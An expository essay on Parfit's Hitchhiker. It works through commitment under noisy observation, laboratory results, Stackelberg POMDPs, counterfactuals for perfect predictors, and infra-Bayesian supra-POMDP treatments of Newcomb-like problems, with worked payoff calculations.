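Suppose the hitchhiker can take the device for free. If the driver sees perfectly whether she has it, he picks up only hitchhikers who do, so she takes it and earns 999,000. Now suppose his signal is wrong once in a thousand times. Then she cannot take the device in a pure equilibrium, where neither of them randomises and each one's plan is best given the other's. If she did, the driver would know her plan and be certain that she has the device, so he would treat any signal that she lacks it as an error and pick her up anyway. She would then do better without the device,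 because she could still get the ride, refuse to pay and keep 1,000.

In the only pure equilibrium, the hitchhiker goes without the device, and the driver treats any good signal as an error and leaves everyone behind, so she earns nothing.

The argument does not depend on the size of the error. With a perfect signal, a bad reading can only mean that she has departed from her plan, so the driver acts on it. If the signal can be wrong, a driver who is certain of her plan always attributes a bad reading to error. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) state more generally that if the second mover always has a single best response, the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as a game in which both players choose simultaneously.

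A small cost of looking can have the same effect, because someone who is sure of the answer won't pay to check it. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games such a cost reduces payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe the leader. But when the driver could pay 5 to simulate the hitchhiker, one equilibrium in which both players randomised kept nearly all the rides.

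### When both sides randomise

Randomising also avoids Bagwell's result. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens show that his conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria, and they find no justification for this restriction in the literature. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

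The hitchhiker's game has a mixed equilibrium too. Let y be the probability that she takes the device, and b the probability that the driver takes her after a bad signal. After a good signal he always takes her. Each player's probability must make the other indifferent, since players randomise only between options of equal expected value.

The driver is indifferent after a bad signal if she then has the device with probability 0.1:

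0.1y / [0.1y + 0.9(1 − y)] = 0.1, so y = 0.5.

The hitchhiker is indifferent if the device and going without it have the same expected value:

(0.9 + 0.1b) × 999,000 = (0.1 + 0.9b) × 1,000,000, so b = 799,100/800,100 ≈ 0.99875.

With these values, a hitchhiker with the device gets a ride with probability 0.999875, so her expected payoff after paying the driver is about 998,875. A hitchhiker without it gets a ride with probability 0.998875 and keeps the full million, so her expected payoff is the same. After a good signal, the driver thinks it 90% likely that she has the device, and taking her earns him 800 on average. After a bad signal, taking her earns him 0.1 × 1,000 − 100 = 0 on average, the same as leaving her. Neither the hitchhiker nor the driver can do better by changing plan, so this is an equilibrium.

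The driver turns away only about one in 800 hitchhikers who give a bad signal. A ride is worth a thousand times its price, so a small difference in the chance of rescue is enough to offset the payment. The driver has adjusted his rates until the two chances of rescue differ by almost exactly 0.001, which makes (p − q)V equal to pc, so the original condition for paying holds with equality.

Better signals bring the outcome closer to the 999,000 she earns when he sees perfectly.

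| Signal accuracy | How often she takes the device | Chance of a ride after a bad signal | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.99875 | 998,875 |
| 0.99 | 91.7% | 0.99898 | 998,990 |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 0.99900 | 998,999 |

Even at 90% accuracy, she loses only 125 to the noise. She also does better than the 899,100 she got with a fixed sensor of the same accuracy, because a driver who reasons about his signals still gives her a ride after nearly all the bad ones.

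In a mixed equilibrium, the driver gains nothing by turning away one in 800 rather than none, so he has no incentive to keep to that rate. If he drifts towards picking up everyone, the hitchhiker stops taking the device, and he soon has reason to look at his signals again. The figure is easier to believe as a description of many drivers, one in 800 of whom leaves behind anyone who looks unbound.

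The equilibrium without rides also remains. It is rather unstable if the device is free, because the hitchhiker loses nothing by taking one, and drivers would begin to trust good signals if more than one hitchhiker in 82 did so. If the device costs even a little, she has a reason not to be the first to take one. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing between equilibria selects the mixed one when observation is close to perfect.

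Other theorists have tested how widely commitment keeps its value when observation is imperfect. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allow several leaders and followers. They find that at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise, provided the payoffs contain no special coincidences. The hitchhiker's payoffs do contain one, since being left behind is worth zero with or without the device, but the calculation above covers her case directly. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover buy a more precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

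### What followers did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller had students play a small game like Bagwell's for money. The leader could commit, which earned 4.80 German marks if the follower accommodated and 1.60 if not, or hold out, which earned 6.40 or 3.20 respectively. Holding out paid more whatever the follower did, as going without the device does. The follower wanted to accommodate only a leader who had committed, and saw a signal of the leader's choice that was wrong either 1% or 10% of the time.

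Commitment kept its value for experienced players. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, only 7 of 20 committed in the first round, which seemed to support Bagwell, but 14 did by the fifth. In a separate ten-round session at that noise level, 9 of 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds.

It is less clear that they had found the mixed equilibrium. Followers who saw a signal of commitment declined to accommodate in only about 8% of cases. In the round-by-round results, those who saw the opposite signal accommodated in 14 of 102 cases (about 14%), whereas the mixed equilibrium requires about 49% with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10% noise. Huck and Müller could not reject the equilibrium for the final rounds, partly because followers rarely saw the opposite signal. Over all rounds, followers seem mostly to have believed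 the signal they saw.

A fixed sensor also behaves like that. Against followers who obey every signal, a leader facing 10% noise earns 4.48 on average by committing and 3.52 by holding out. The leaders could have learned this without computing an equilibrium, so they would have done well using a POMDP that treated the followers as part of the environment.

### Leaders who commit to a policy

In a Stackelberg game, which Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, one player commits and another responds. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each values eating together at her own favourite at 2, eating together at the other's favourite at 1, and eating apart at 0. If they choose simultaneously, meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. If one commits to her favourite first, the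 other does best to join her, and the friend who committed gets 2.

A leader can also commit to choosing among her actions with fixed probabilities. According to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), this gives her a payoff at least as high as any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at the same time.

Suppose the hitchhiker commits to taking the device exactly half the time. The driver knows this, but his signal about her actual choice is still only 90% accurate. He is willing to take her after either signal. If he takes her whenever he is indifferent, she earns 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 999,500, compared with 998,875 in the mixed equilibrium. She takes the device equally often in both cases, but in the equilibrium she remains free to take it less often, so the driver has to turn away a few people to make that unprofitable. He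 doesn't have to do this when she is the leader, because she has already committed to her rule.

This assumes that the driver can learn the traveller's policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that a player leads only if the follower can observe that player's policy. A driver who meets the traveller once sees one signal about one choice, which tells him little about how likely she is to choose each option. A program whose source code is public could lead more easily than a stranded traveller.

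### The Stackelberg POMDP

The leader's problem can still be written as a single-agent model. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) does this by making the follower's adaptation part of the leader's environment. The model is meant for settings such as an online marketplace that commits to rules for displaying sellers while the sellers' pricing algorithms adapt to those rules.

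Each episode has two phases. In the response phase, the follower's algorithm repeatedly inputs a situation from the game to the leader's policy and updates itself based on the action the policy takes. After a fixed number of these queries, it selects the follower's strategy. The leader receives no reward in this phase. In the reward phase, the two play the actual game once from the beginning, and the leader receives her reward.

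One of their example response algorithms is a follower who tries several policies in turn and keeps whichever earned most. Suppose the driver tries "leave" and "take" once each in practice runs. Leaving earns him 0, and taking earns him 900 if the hitchhiker's policy pays in that run and −100 if it refuses. He therefore takes her in the real game with probability x, as does the driver who runs one simulated copy of her. Her best policy is again to always pay.

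A more careful driver gives her a reason to pay less often. Suppose he runs ten practice rides and takes her if they make a profit overall, which requires at least two payments. Her best policy is then to pay about three times in four, for an expected payoff of about 999,220. A driver who knew x exactly would accept anyone who paid more than one time in ten, since that covers the cost of the ride.

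As with the simulated copy, the leader must not be able to tell practice from the real game. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider only memoryless policies, under which the leader can use everything she has seen in the current play of the game but has no record of earlier questions. They prove that each commitment in the original game corresponds to one such policy with the same expected reward, so the best memoryless policy is the best commitment against that response algorithm.

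Learning has to account for both the reward phase and the response phase. Updates based only on the reward phase can provably push the leader, on average, towards a worse policy. For the hitchhiker, such updates leave out the rescue term, as the ordinary policy gradient does. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show that skipping the response phase can also make learning fail. In a game they construct, neither Q-learning nor policy-gradient learning finds the leader's best policy if the follower immediately responds perfectly, because the learner never visits some of the situations that determined the follower's response.

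The construction does not specify whether the driver is rational. His algorithm can search for an equilibrium, learn by trial and error or follow a crude rule, and the theorem holds in each case. For the hitchhiker, he is still part of the environment, but this environment can query her policy before it responds.

### Why a modeller might not assume a rational driver

Bell and colleagues accept that Stackelberg games can describe some of the same situations as their Newcomb-like processes, with the maker of an autonomous car as leader and human drivers as followers. But a Stackelberg game assumes that the followers respond in the way that is best for them, and Bell and colleagues doubt that people on the road do this. Most people probably don't reason well about rare disasters such as crashes, and they use simplified pictures of how a car behaves even when better information is available.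 A Newcomb-like process can represent any reaction to the agent's policy.

They acknowledge that their choice has a drawback. Analysts can use game theory to advise all the players at once and predict where they will end up, but can use this model only to advise one agent in an environment that somebody else has to describe. A description based on watching drivers when few hitchhikers carried devices may no longer hold once most of them do. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that it is correct to treat other agents as part of the environment while their behaviour is fixed, but not while they are still adapting.

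The sensor seems the better model for a driver who picks up only one stranded stranger in his life. He can't know what share of such people are bound to pay, so he can hardly discount a bad signal by the right amount. The case for treating him as a player is stronger if he drives that road every week and remembers who paid.

An experiment could distinguish a sensor from a player. The experimenter gives the device to 20% of hitchhikers on one road and 60% on another, tells the drivers these figures, and provides the same 90% accurate signal on both roads. A driver who works as a sensor responds to a bad signal the same way on both roads. After a bad signal, a player leaves the hitchhiker on the first road but takes her on the second, where she still has a 14.3% chance of having the device. If the experimenter then raises the cost of a ride from 100 to 200, the player needs a 20% chance and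 leaves her on the second road too, while the sensor behaves as before.

The experimenter has to set the shares, because hitchhikers who chose for themselves would respond to the drivers, and this would change what the signal means from week to week. The drivers also need time, because one who acts on habit may look like a sensor for the first few rides and like a player after a few hundred.

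## Perfect prediction and situations that never occur

A perfect driver, with p = 1 and q = 0, never brings a refuser to town, though a driver who makes occasional mistakes sometimes does. If a hitchhiker brought to town by a perfect driver asks what would happen if she refused to pay, she is asking about a history that cannot occur. Theorists have tried several ways to answer this question, and some of them remove her reason to pay.

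### A refuser in town

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* begins by noting that although readers of the online forum LessWrong largely agree that the hitchhiker should pay a perfect driver, the problem is surprisingly hard to state formally. Suppose someone asks whether a hitchhiker who never pays is acting rationally in town. A perfect driver would not have given her a ride, so the question implies both that she is in town and that she isn't. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove both that she keeps her million and that she loses it.

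The driver faces the same difficulty. He has to predict whether she would pay if he took her to town, but if she would refuse, a driver who predicts perfectly could not have taken her there. The definition of a perfect predictor therefore seems to depend on what a refuser would do in a situation she could not be in.

A tiny error rate makes the question meaningful. Suppose the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, rescues any hitchhiker if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay now reaches town 0.01% of the time. Even if the driver draws 120, we can ask what she would have done in town if he had drawn 1.

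*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* objects to treating a perfect driver as one who errs very rarely, because an agent may reasonably want to act differently when facing a perfect predictor than when facing a fallible one, however low the fallible one's error rate. A hitchhiker who has reached town can suspect that a fallible driver misjudged her, but not that a perfect driver did.

Another proposal is that the driver predicts whether putting this hitchhiker in town would be logically coherent. If it would be, he can count on being paid. But it is unclear what it means for the hitchhiker to commit to refusing to pay in an impossible situation. All contradictory situations also seem to be the same situation, since every statement is true in each of them.

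### Responses to impossible inputs

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* solves this by separating what the agent observes from the situation she is in. A fixed procedure turns a sequence of observations, such as the desert followed by the town, into a label for a model of the world. Her decision algorithm can take the label and return an action even if no agent with that algorithm could ever be in the situation the label describes.

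To predict what a refuser would do, the driver runs her algorithm on the label for the observations that a payer would make in town. The algorithm returns "refuse", so the driver leaves her behind. He doesn't have to suppose that a refuser is in town, because the algorithm specifies a response to this input even if she will never receive it.

A commitment to refuse in town is now meaningful too, because a refuser's algorithm specifies what to do if she observes the town. She would know that her model of the world rules out this observation, but her model could be wrong.

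The policies in the earlier models already work this way. A refuser has x = 0 whether or not she gets to town, so J(x) gives every policy a value without contradiction, even with a perfect driver. A driver who runs a copy of a refuser in a simulated town also gives the copy an input that the real refuser will never receive.

The method needs care if several sequences of observations lead to the same world model. Suppose a hitchhiker pays if she arrives by day and refuses if she arrives at night. The driver cannot predict whether she will pay in town without specifying the time of arrival, so the model has to include the time even though the payoffs don't depend on it. The method also gives little help with questions about mathematical facts, such as what would follow if the thousandth digit of pi were even.

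An update to *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* acknowledges that updateless decision theory already uses something very similar, because its policies include entries for observations the agent could not consistently make. The main addition is to make those entries explicit and define the driver's forecast in terms of them.

### The limit of fewer mistakes

If policies are judged from the desert, a nearly perfect driver is a good approximation to a perfect one. When p = 1, the value of a policy differs from its value under a perfect driver by q(1 − x)(V − cx), which is at most qV and so shrinks to zero with q. If the driver mistakenly rescues one refuser in 10,000, the difference is at most 100. Always paying is worth 999,000 whatever q is, and it remains the best policy when q is small.

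The approximation fails for a refuser's payoff once she is in town.

| Rate of mistaken rescue, q | Refusing, judged from the desert | Refusing, given arrival in town |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The last column is the refuser's expected payoff from reaching town divided by her chance of getting there. This is qV/q, or 1,000,000, for any positive q, but it is undefined at q = 0 because both quantities are zero.

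An evidential hitchhiker in town therefore refuses to pay for every positive q, because refusing is worth 1,000,000 and paying is worth 999,000. With a perfect driver, her expected value for refusing is undefined. She could use the limit as q approaches zero and refuse, or she could reason that her arrival proves she will pay, so she has nothing to decide, but the definition of evidential decision theory supports neither approach.

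A causal hitchhiker can still assign a value to refusing to pay, because she holds the rescue fixed and imagines only a different action. That value is 1,000,000 even at q = 0. But she is imagining a history in which the driver was wrong, which contradicts the description of the problem.

### Keeping only the histories that agree

A modeller can also represent perfect prediction by listing all combinations of forecast and action and discarding those in which the two differ. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) develops a general mathematical language for this. Partial Markov categories describe random processes that can fail. A component called a comparator passes on its two inputs if they are equal and fails otherwise. The remaining probabilities may add up to less than one, so the modeller then normalises them, or rescales them to add up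 to one.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 1,000 or nothing. Once the comparator removes every history in which the prediction and the choice differ, one-boxing is worth 1,000 and two-boxing is worth 1. In the hitchhiker problem, only two histories remain. Either the driver expects the hitchhiker to pay and she pays, or he expects her to refuse and leaves her in the desert. Paying is worth 999,000 and refusing is worth nothing, so paying is the better choice under this method.

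This is surprising for an evidential theory, which normally recommends refusing to pay once the hitchhiker has seen the town. Di Lavore and Román likewise find that their method recommends one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, a result they also call surprising. This seems to happen because their calculation conditions on the agent's action but averages over what she might have observed, so it evaluates the action as if she had not yet observed anything.

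If the hitchhiker also conditions on being in town, only histories in which she pays remain. Histories in which she refuses have total probability zero, so their probabilities can't be rescaled to sum to one. Di Lavore and Román note that a normalisation is unique only if the process has some chance of succeeding. The undefined entry in the table is a case in which the process has no chance of succeeding.

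Discarding histories can also distort a randomised policy. Suppose the hitchhiker pays with probability 0.75, and the model gives the forecast "pay" an initial probability of 0.1. Forecast and action agree on paying with probability 0.075 and on refusing with probability 0.225. After these probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, she pays only a quarter of the time, although her policy has not changed. If the two forecasts start out equally likely, she pays three-quarters of the time, as her policy specifies. The modeller therefore has to choose the starting odds carefully, although they make no difference if she always pays or always refuses.

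The method also cannot distinguish between a driver who responds to the hitchhiker's reasoning and a correlation with no such response. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and slightly pleasant. Di Lavore and Román find that their method recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the gene. They accept that causal decision theory does better in this case.

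### Sets of models and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism also allows probabilities that add up to less than one, but it doesn't rescale them. It is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose environment may be too complicated to model exactly, perhaps because it contains someone who is predicting them. An infra-Bayesian agent can describe its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent uses, and judge each policy by the worst result that any distribution in the set gives.

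Suppose the hitchhiker knows only that between 20% and 60% of drivers are kind. Hailing a car is then worth between 200,000 and 600,000. Walking to the well is worth 300,000, so she walks. A Bayesian who settled on 40% would hail a car.

A supra-POMDP is a POMDP in which each state-action pair leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the agent plans for the worst of them. In a fuzzy supra-POMDP, the probabilities in a distribution may also add up to less than one, and the missing probability stands for a logical contradiction.

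The agent measures each outcome by its loss, which is how far it falls short of the best outcome in the model. She scores a policy by the highest expected loss that the set allows, and tries to minimize this score. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts as if she had received the best outcome.

In a model of a perfect predictor, the state records the policy the predictor has forecast and everything the agent has observed so far. At the start, every forecast is possible, and the agent does not assign probabilities to the forecasts. If the agent's action matches the forecast policy, the next observation follows the ordinary probabilities of the problem. If it doesn't match, that branch loses all its probability. When an episode ends, the process starts again with every forecast possible.

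### Newcomb's problem with missing probability

With an opaque box, there are two possible forecasts and two policies. The best outcome in the model is $1,000,000, because the agent can never two-box when the box is full. The table gives the loss in dollars.

| Forecast | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, so the box is full | Gets $1,000,000: loss 0 | Contradiction: loss 0 |
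| Two-box, so the box is empty | Contradiction: loss 0 | Gets $1,000: loss 999,000 |
| Worst case | 0 | 999,000 |

She therefore one-boxes. For each policy, the worst case is that the predictor is right, so the model has the same solution as an ordinary environment in which one-boxing fills the box.

Sometimes only part of the probability disappears. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner will pay him. He may send her a letter saying that either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. He sends it only if this is true.

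If the blackmailer correctly forecasts that she would pay, she gets the letter and pays 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, she has termites and gets no letter. Her expected loss is 990 + 10,000 = 10,990. If he correctly forecasts that she would refuse, she gets a letter only when she has termites, and her expected loss is 10,000.

Wrong forecasts do not make either figure worse. If the predictor expects an owner to pay but she would refuse, she contradicts the forecast whenever she gets a letter. That removes 99% of the probability and leaves the 1% chance of termites, so her expected loss is again 10,000. If he expects her to refuse but she would pay, the only letter she could get leads to a contradiction, and her loss is zero. The owner should therefore refuse.

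An evidential agent would pay, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. A causal agent would refuse, but would also two-box in Newcomb's problem. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the better policy in both problems.

### A payer left in the desert

This method fails for the hitchhiker. Her best outcome is a free ride, so paying in town has a loss of 1,000 and staying in the desert has a loss of 1,000,000.

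| Forecast | Hitchhiker would pay | Hitchhiker would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, so the driver takes her | Pays in town: loss 1,000 | Contradiction: loss 0 |
| Refuse, so he leaves her | Stays in the desert: loss 1,000,000 | Stays in the desert: loss 1,000,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The worst-case losses are equal, so the hitchhiker has no reason to prefer paying. They are equal because of the lower left entry, where the driver wrongly predicts that a payer won't pay and leaves her in the desert. A perfect driver would never make that mistake, but the model rules out a wrong forecast only when the hitchhiker acts against it. She could act against this one only by paying in town, and she never gets there because the driver has left her in the desert.

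In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, a one-boxer can always expose a wrong forecast because she always makes a choice. If both boxes are transparent and the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the agent faces the same difficulty as the hitchhiker. The worst case for every policy includes an empty box, so the agent learns to expect one whatever she plans to do with a full box.

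### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

Infra-Bayesianism classifies problems by how an agent's policy can affect what happens to her. In a causal problem, her policy affects what happens only through the actions she takes, as in an ordinary POMDP. In an acausal problem, what happens can depend on her policy in any way, including on what she would do in situations that never arise.

Pseudocausal problems lie between these. The predictor may be wrong about the agent, but if she then acts against his forecast, the result is a contradiction. This counts as the best outcome for her. Her policy therefore affects the world by making some histories inconsistent.

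For these predictor problems, pseudocausality requires the best policy to differ from any worse policy in at least one situation that has nonzero probability under the worse policy. Parfit's Hitchhiker violates this condition when the driver predicts perfectly, because the policies of paying and refusing differ only in town, and a hitchhiker who would refuse has no chance of getting there.

Informally, the developers ask whether an agent would have a good chance of reaching a situation where she could prove the predictor wrong if he had mispredicted her. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads he asks the agent for $100, and on tails he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. If he wrongly predicts that she would refuse, she can prove him wrong by paying when the coin lands heads, which happens half the time.

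Measured against the best outcome of $10,000, a payer whom the predictor predicts correctly has an expected loss of $5,050. If he wrongly expects her to refuse, she gets nothing on tails and causes a contradiction on heads, so her expected loss is $5,000. Her worst case is therefore the correct prediction. A refuser's worst case is a loss of $10,000, so the agent pays.

One of the developers has commented that Parfit's Hitchhiker with a perfect predictor is a legitimate acausal problem but cannot be represented as an infra-POMDP, a type of model that includes supra-POMDPs. The calculation above supports this. A modeller can write down the states and transitions, but the resulting model no longer favours paying.

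The modeller can restore the preference for paying by allowing only the forecast that matches the hitchhiker's actual policy. Always paying then has a loss of 1,000, and always refusing has a loss of 1,000,000. But this makes the initial state depend on her policy, and in an ordinary POMDP neither the initial state nor the transitions can depend on the policy.

An acausal model can also be used to work out what the hitchhiker should do after she reaches town. Ordinary conditioning divides by the probability of what she has observed, which led to zero divided by zero for refusing. The infra-Bayesian update can leave the probabilities unscaled and add the value of the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. Being left in the desert has value 0, so paying and refusing keep their ex ante values. With a perfect driver, these are 999,000 for paying and 0 for refusing, so she pays.

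### A small chance of rescue for everyone

Suppose the driver again rescues one in 10,000 of the people he expects to refuse. The problem is now pseudocausal, because refusers sometimes reach town. If he wrongly expects someone to refuse, that person also has a small chance of reaching town and revealing the mistake by paying.

In a single encounter, this still doesn't give her a reason to pay. If the driver expects her to refuse, she stays in the desert with probability 0.9999 whether she would pay or refuse. Otherwise, paying causes a contradiction and refusing gets her a free ride. A contradiction counts the same as a free ride, so paying and refusing have the same worst-case loss of 999,900.

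A modeller could break the tie by giving a contradiction an infinite reward, which makes it better than any real outcome. Any chance of exposing a mistake then excludes that mistake from the worst case. The payer's worst case becomes a correct forecast, with a loss of 1,000, so she pays even in a single encounter. If the driver is perfect, the chance of exposing a mistake is zero and the two policies remain tied.

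The developers advise against infinite rewards. An agent usually has several hypotheses about her environment, and if an infinite reward is possible under one of them, that hypothesis outweighs all the others. She would then choose an action just because that hypothesis had ruled it out, however bad its consequences under the others.

Repeated encounters can break the tie without infinite rewards. Suppose the hitchhiker survives being left behind and judges a policy by its average loss per encounter. A contradiction in any encounter removes the whole history from the calculation, including losses from earlier encounters. If the driver misjudges a payer every time, the histories that remain after n encounters have a total probability of 0.9999ⁿ.

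The worst case need not involve a mistake every time, since each mistake removes some of the probability. If the driver misjudges her m times in n encounters, her expected average loss is

0.9999ᵐ × [1,000 + 999,000 × m/n].

For each n, the table uses the m that makes this as large as possible.

| Number of encounters | Worst-case average loss, always paying | Worst-case average loss, always refusing |
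|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| 2 | 999,800 | 999,900 |
| 10,000 | About 368,000 | 999,900 |
| 100,000 | About 37,100 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 | About 4,100 | 999,900 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,900 |

Paying is already slightly better with two encounters. By ten million encounters, the worst case for a payer is a driver who always judges her correctly, and she loses only the price of the ride. If the driver rescued 1% of the people he expected not to pay, the same would be true after about 99,000 encounters.

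### The learning result and its conditions

The developers prove a general version of this result for repeated problems with a fixed number of steps per episode, finitely many possible observations and bounded losses. If the problem is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss in the fuzzy supra-POMDP approaches the lowest loss in the actual problem as the weight the agent gives to later episodes approaches the weight it gives to the present one. Policies that are optimal for the fuzzy supra-POMDP in this limit are also optimal for the actual problem.

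The proof works because, under the best policy, any episode that goes worse than it should because of a wrong forecast removes at least a fixed share of the remaining probability (0.0001 for the hitchhiker). The worst case can therefore include only a limited number of such episodes before too little probability remains for them to matter, and their effect on the average disappears over a long enough series.

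The result also matters for an agent that starts without knowing which model is correct. Such an agent has low regret if she does nearly as well as if she had known the correct model from the start. If the fuzzy supra-POMDP is among her hypotheses, she can have low regret only if she comes to follow a policy that is good for it. For a pseudocausal problem, such a policy is also good for the actual problem. The theorem does not provide a learning algorithm or the number of encounters she would need.

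That number can be very large, because the fewer mistaken rescues the driver makes, the more encounters it takes before paying is clearly better in the worst case. For any positive rate of mistaken rescues, this happens after enough encounters. But if the number of encounters is fixed and the rate shrinks to zero, the two policies approach a tie. The answer therefore depends on which limit the modeller takes first, a problem that did not arise when we compared policies directly from the desert.

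Repeating the encounter with a perfect driver doesn't help. A payer can be left in the desert every time without contradiction, so the worst-case losses remain equal. This resembles stuck exploration, where a learner never carries out the test that would correct her estimate, but here the persistent error is in the driver's forecast.
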